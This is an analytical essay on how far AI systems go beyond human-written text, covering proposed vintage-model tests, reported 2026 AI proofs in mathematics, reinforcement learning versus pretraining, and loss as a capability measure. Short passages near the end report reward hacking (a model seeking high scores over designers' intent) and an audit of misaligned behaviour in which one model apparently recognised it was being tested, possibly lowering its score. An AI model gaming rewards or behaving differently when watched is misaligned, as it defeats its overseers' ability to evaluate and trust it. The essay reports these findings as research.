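A better test would begin with a vintage model that can do ordinary research with the ideas of its time. Researchers could check this by training a second copy on the same text plus the discovery itself. If the second copy can't solve problems in general relativity after training on Einstein's papers, the first copy's failure to invent the theory isn't evidence about its ability to invent. If the second copy uses the theory well and the first never finds it, the failure is much better evidence about that ability.

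The system would also need time to work, notes it can return to, freedom to recover from wrong answers and a way to keep learning. Its prompts should come from what scientists of the period wrote about their problems, because a modern prompt can reveal which problem matters. Whoever designs its rewards should also avoid using the later answer. Graders would have to judge whether the new theory is simple and explains more than the old one, as Mullainathan recommends. They would also have to check whether later knowledge leaked in before accepting a success.

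Testing a model on one discovery wouldn't be enough. The tests should include cases where the conservative explanation was right, such as Neptune, and cases where it was wrong, such as Vulcan. If they included only the second kind, a system that proposed a revolutionary theory for every anomaly would appear highly intelligent.

A shortage of old text may be the biggest obstacle. A trillion tokens from before 1931 may be enough only for a model like the original ChatGPT, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave even less text. More efficient training might make up for some of this. Researchers could also choose a recent discovery, since far more recent text is available and it doesn't need scanning. Luo and colleagues cite models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest of which has 4 billion weights. But recent ideas often circulate in talks, emails and drafts before anyone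 publishes them, so it is harder to say when a discovery entered the record.

If a model trained only on text from before a discovery succeeded in making it, researchers could repeat the training with and without the period's surviving letters, notebooks and drafts. If only the model trained on those records made the discovery, they would have supplied something that the finished papers lacked. If both models made it equally often, a model could make a discovery of that importance from finished papers without such records.

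## What the strongest systems took from human output and what they added

The vintage models are too weak to show how far a model can go beyond the text it learned from. In mathematics, the strongest models of late 2026 have gone far beyond it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it.

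In 1859, Bernhard Riemann posed a problem about the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers s. The values of s where this function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on the vertical line where the real part of s is 1/2.

Other well-known problems were solved in the same few weeks. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. This result implies that no one can compute the permanent of a matrix (the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus) with polynomially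 many additions and multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. For n = 10,000, that is a billion operations, ignoring constant factors, compared with a trillion for the method students learn.

AI systems now surpass people in parts of mathematics. People still contributed to some of the results, though *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It is still an open question where the systems' ability came from.

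### Prediction, practice and search

A system like Claude first learns to predict text, then practises by reinforcement learning, and may search for days on a hard problem. People's writing supplies most of the material for prediction, but engineers choose which writing to use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this choice matters. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations from different years. At their largest scale, improvements in the text cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, while improvements in the recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

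The later collections drew on more of the web and had better filters. A filter that keeps clear explanations and drops muddled ones adds a judgement that the individual documents don't contain. Patel and Han's models were small and their test questions fairly easy, so the balance may differ in the largest systems.

Reinforcement learning uses more than human outputs, because its training signal depends on the model's own attempts. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI first became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up this kind of training for reasoning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the two companies' recent disclosures. Each environment is a type of task with a way of scoring attempts. People design many of these tasks and often supply the right answers,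 but they don't have to write down how to reach those answers.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a search a few months before the Riemann proof. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model with separate jobs. Two developed the key ideas and 13 contributed to them. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. They raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but didn't prove the hypothesis.

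The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words, which would take someone writing 2,000 words a day about 32 years. Mathematicians leave most of their failed attempts out of their papers, but the system could make and discard its own. It ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and the subagents refereed one another's work.

Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks this helped, because Claude at first expressed doubt that it could make any progress. Claude may have picked up this doubt from human writing about how hard open problems are and how limited AI is. If so, Claude learned both its mathematics and an outdated estimate of its own ability from human writing.

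Neither company has published the text it trained these systems on, its full set of reinforcement-learning tasks, or how it divides computing between the training stages. The text may not all be written by humans, since 机器之心 lists synthetic data (training material that models generate) among the main uses of Anthropic's computing.

This secrecy makes it hard to trace where an idea came from. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

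### Does practice create ability or only make it reliable?

Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as "unlocking" a capability that pretrained models already had. Researchers disagree about whether that is all it does. They often test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

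A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%, so a low score on single attempts can miss an ability that shows up over many attempts.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave early evidence that practice can greatly improve a model. The company trained another model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no worked solutions to copy. Its single-attempt score on an American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

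Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more of the problems. A hypothetical base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. If training raises the first figure to 90% and cuts the second to zero, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it within 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%. On this account, training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but can make it lose some rarer solutions.

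Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Answers in that school competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would hit the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to guard against this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and found that the trained model kept its lead under this measure as the number of attempts grew.

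Another reply was that the training had been too short. *ProRL* (2025) reports more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning traces, so the experiment didn't begin from human text alone.

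The answer also depends on how large k, the number of attempts, can reasonably be. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so it has a 0.02% chance of succeeding within 256. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% a step, it will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. A large enough difference in reliability is a difference in ability, and going from one in a million to one in three seems more than large enough. The base model would almost certainly find the proof within ten million attempts, but that is weak evidence that it already had the ability, because a program that typed at random would also produce the proof eventually.

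The best evidence from 2026 on the size of the effect comes from much larger models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI's disclosure of its models' pretraining losses by publishing Anthropic's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 took from the charts:

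| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also predicted text equally well, each with a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

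Some of the gain must come from the extra computing o1 and o3 do when they write out long reasoning before answering. The scores also don't show what GPT-4o's base model would have achieved with thousands of attempts. The scores are strong evidence that training after the prediction stage makes models more capable in practice, but only indirect evidence on Yue's question.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of the effect for models whose weights anyone can download. Among those that reason before answering, capability with skill at predicting text held fixed rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half the progress may have come from something other than better prediction, which could include distillation from stronger models as well as practice. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over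 to private models.

The timing of progress also points to reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models and other models, where reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. He suspects that each company was scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning at the time. Others attribute Anthropic's later speedup to AI agents that help its researchers write code, and the dates alone can't rule that out.

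### What better prediction measures

Pachocki describes the predictor in a modern system as a compressor, because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so one with probability 1/4 takes two bits. If OpenAI's losses use natural logarithms, GPT-4o could compress a million tokens of the company's code to about 163 kilobytes, and GPT-6.2 Astra to about 137. To compress the code further than GPT-4o can, a model must find regularities that GPT-4o missed.

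Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI would need six and a half years to get from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's at the earlier rate, and 11 months at the later one.

Such a sudden change could have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also began to fall faster. It fell by 0.029 in the 14 months to April 2026 and by 0.025 in the next seven. This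 makes a pure artefact less likely, although the change is much smaller than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If a new method divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole code equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. The improvement from GPT-4, at about 0.91, to GPT-4o could therefore be larger than the small difference between their figures. Mowshowitz observes that if the figures are right, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining.

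A model's loss can fall for different reasons. For example, it might know more of the company's naming habits, or it might be better at working out what a programmer was trying to do, and the average loss doesn't separate the two. 机器之心 reports better evidence from OpenAI, which also found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. These models must be doing more of the reasoning internally, although the skull networks show that two networks can produce the same output in very different ways. So a model that predicts better may have learned some way of producing what people produced without recovering the way people did it.

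Loss also leaves out much of what a model can do by reasoning at length. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki writes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, yet it makes models far better at mathematics. Perplexity may stay the same partly because companies train models to use reasoning for other purposes, since Hatamizadeh and colleagues improved smaller models' predictions by rewarding thoughts that made the next token more likely.

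Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a bad basis for a limit on AI, the use Pachocki proposes for it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. He also thinks developers could easily make a loss look worse without harming the finished system, for instance by changing the final phase of training or adding another training objective. A base model may therefore have learned more than its loss suggests.

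Researchers also cannot predict from a model's loss which abilities it will have. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, but Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The link Pachocki reports was observed in one company's models, which also had more reinforcement learning and longer searches than earlier ones.

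### New ideas or new combinations?

Williams reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. A system that has read most of the mathematical literature might be well placed to find such a connection, but a new type of mathematics would be harder to trace to existing work.

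The clearest assessments so far concern related results. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that, contrary to mathematicians' expectations, the proof introduced no new concepts. Among the mathematicians whose techniques it used, Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" and Maksym Radziwiłł called its implications "staggering".

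Claude's advance on the proportion of zeros came from seeing that recent work by four mathematicians could be combined with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof represents the zeros by a kind of algebraic expression in which those on the line contribute positive parts and those off it contribute negative parts. It then uses an inequality to estimate the number of positive parts from a few overall totals. The simplest such inequality guarantees that at least S²/Q of the numbers in a list are positive if their sum S is positive and their squares add up to Q. For example, if ten numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 10, at least 6.4 of them, and therefore at least seven, must be positive. Anthropic credits Claude with the "courage" to consider all the zeros together, including those that contribute negative parts.

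Finding such a combination can be very hard. There are about 166 million ways to choose three techniques from a thousand, even before deciding how to apply them. Feynman's path integrals also drew partly on a known idea of Dirac's. So using familiar ideas doesn't by itself make a result less important, but it does mean that the quasi-Riemann proof isn't evidence that models can invent concepts on the scale of general relativity.

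The systems also did more than follow expert opinion. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, but OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4. A model that took a vote among the experts in its training data would probably have got this wrong.

No one can yet say whether the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof contain a new concept or only an enormous number of familiar steps. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

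De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should contain ideas that people can grasp, share and build on. The computer checks establish the theorem, but their argument bears on whether the proof ranks with the best human proofs, which mathematicians value largely for ideas they can use elsewhere. The Riemann proof surpasses every earlier result on the problem, but by that standard it hasn't yet contributed what a great human proof would.

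That could change as people and models digest it. Tao has argued that mathematics should put less weight on being first to prove something and more on explaining results and finding the right proof of each. Mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. If it holds up, comparing it with Claude's will show whether a person and a system with very different histories needed the same ideas.

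### Work that no program can check

Lean can check a proof, but no program can reliably judge a novel or a plan for research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

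Reinforcement learning gives a good reason to expect such a gap. A system can practise a proof millions of times with a reliable score, but a sound scoring rule is much harder to write for a wedding than for a theorem. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that intense training on even one badly designed reward can make a model seek high scores instead of doing what its designers wanted.

Some evidence suggests that the gap isn't permanent. Chakrabarty's fine-tuned models learned from finished books, without any checker, to write prose that trained writers often preferred, though the models wrote only from detailed summaries.

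In Anthropic's automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with larger and stronger base models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, such as acting against users' wishes. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan thinks stronger base models generalise better from training in how to behave, though he calls the evidence preliminary. If he is right, better prediction also helps with tasks that have no exact answer. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score.

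Claude's work on the zeros involved both kinds of task, since a computer could check the proof but not which part of the problem was worth pursuing. Sumner had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a different result that experts considered worthwhile. It also searched 54 papers to check whether the result was new, and recommended that a human number theorist verify it. This is some evidence of judgement about what matters, but it is one success that the company chose to publish. Mathematicians had also been working on the same lower bound for decades, and it is easier to recognise the value of progress on a known problem than to recognise that a new one deserves attention.

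The gap is also hard to measure, because progress is hardest to see on tasks without reliable scores. If two good critics disagree about half the novels they read, a test based on their opinions will miss a modest improvement that would be obvious in a count of solved problems.

### A second education

One way to read these results is that human outputs were enough to produce superhuman mathematicians once the systems could practise. This reading fits Pachocki's view that prediction is the source of a model's intelligence. The published proofs also support it, because they rely heavily on human ideas, at least where people understand them. As Patel argued, practice could hardly have started without human text.

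The alternative is that practice gave the systems a developmental history of their own, which did some of what training and experience do for a mathematician. GPT-4o and o3 learned to predict text about equally well, but later training made them very different. During reinforcement learning, a system attempts problems, fails, and changes as a result. Richardson and colleagues locate intelligence in this kind of activity, and Sutton calls for systems that learn from how the world responds to their actions.

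The amount of feedback a system receives is a poor guide to how much practice can add. As Turing saw, an attempt graded right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. A hundred million such grades would fit in 12.5 megabytes, while a base model may learn from ten trillion tokens. Yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player with the results of 4.9 million games, which would fit in about 0.6 megabytes. It also learned from its own searches, which revealed consequences of the rules that no one had written down. A system can do the same in mathematics, starting from axioms and known theorems.

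The second reading seems closer to how these systems came to be, but their history has little in common with a human one. Claude improved the bound on the zeros without a childhood, a mentor or years spent on a wrong idea. Sixty copies worked at once, and the 30 that found nothing used a day and a half of computing rather than the careers of 30 people. Engineers can also copy the weights that result from practice, so a new copy doesn't have to repeat it. Much of the human history is still present in the techniques the systems use, which mathematicians spent generations finding.

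The Riemann proof doesn't show how much of this practice was necessary. To find out, a company could take two copies of one base model, train one by reinforcement learning, and leave the other unchanged. It would then give both copies Lean and a set of unsolved problems, and give the unchanged copy extra computing for search, equal to what the other had used for practice. If the unchanged copy proved as much, prediction and search would have been enough. If it kept failing on problems that the trained copy solved, the trained copy would have learned something from practice that the human record and a longer search couldn't replace.
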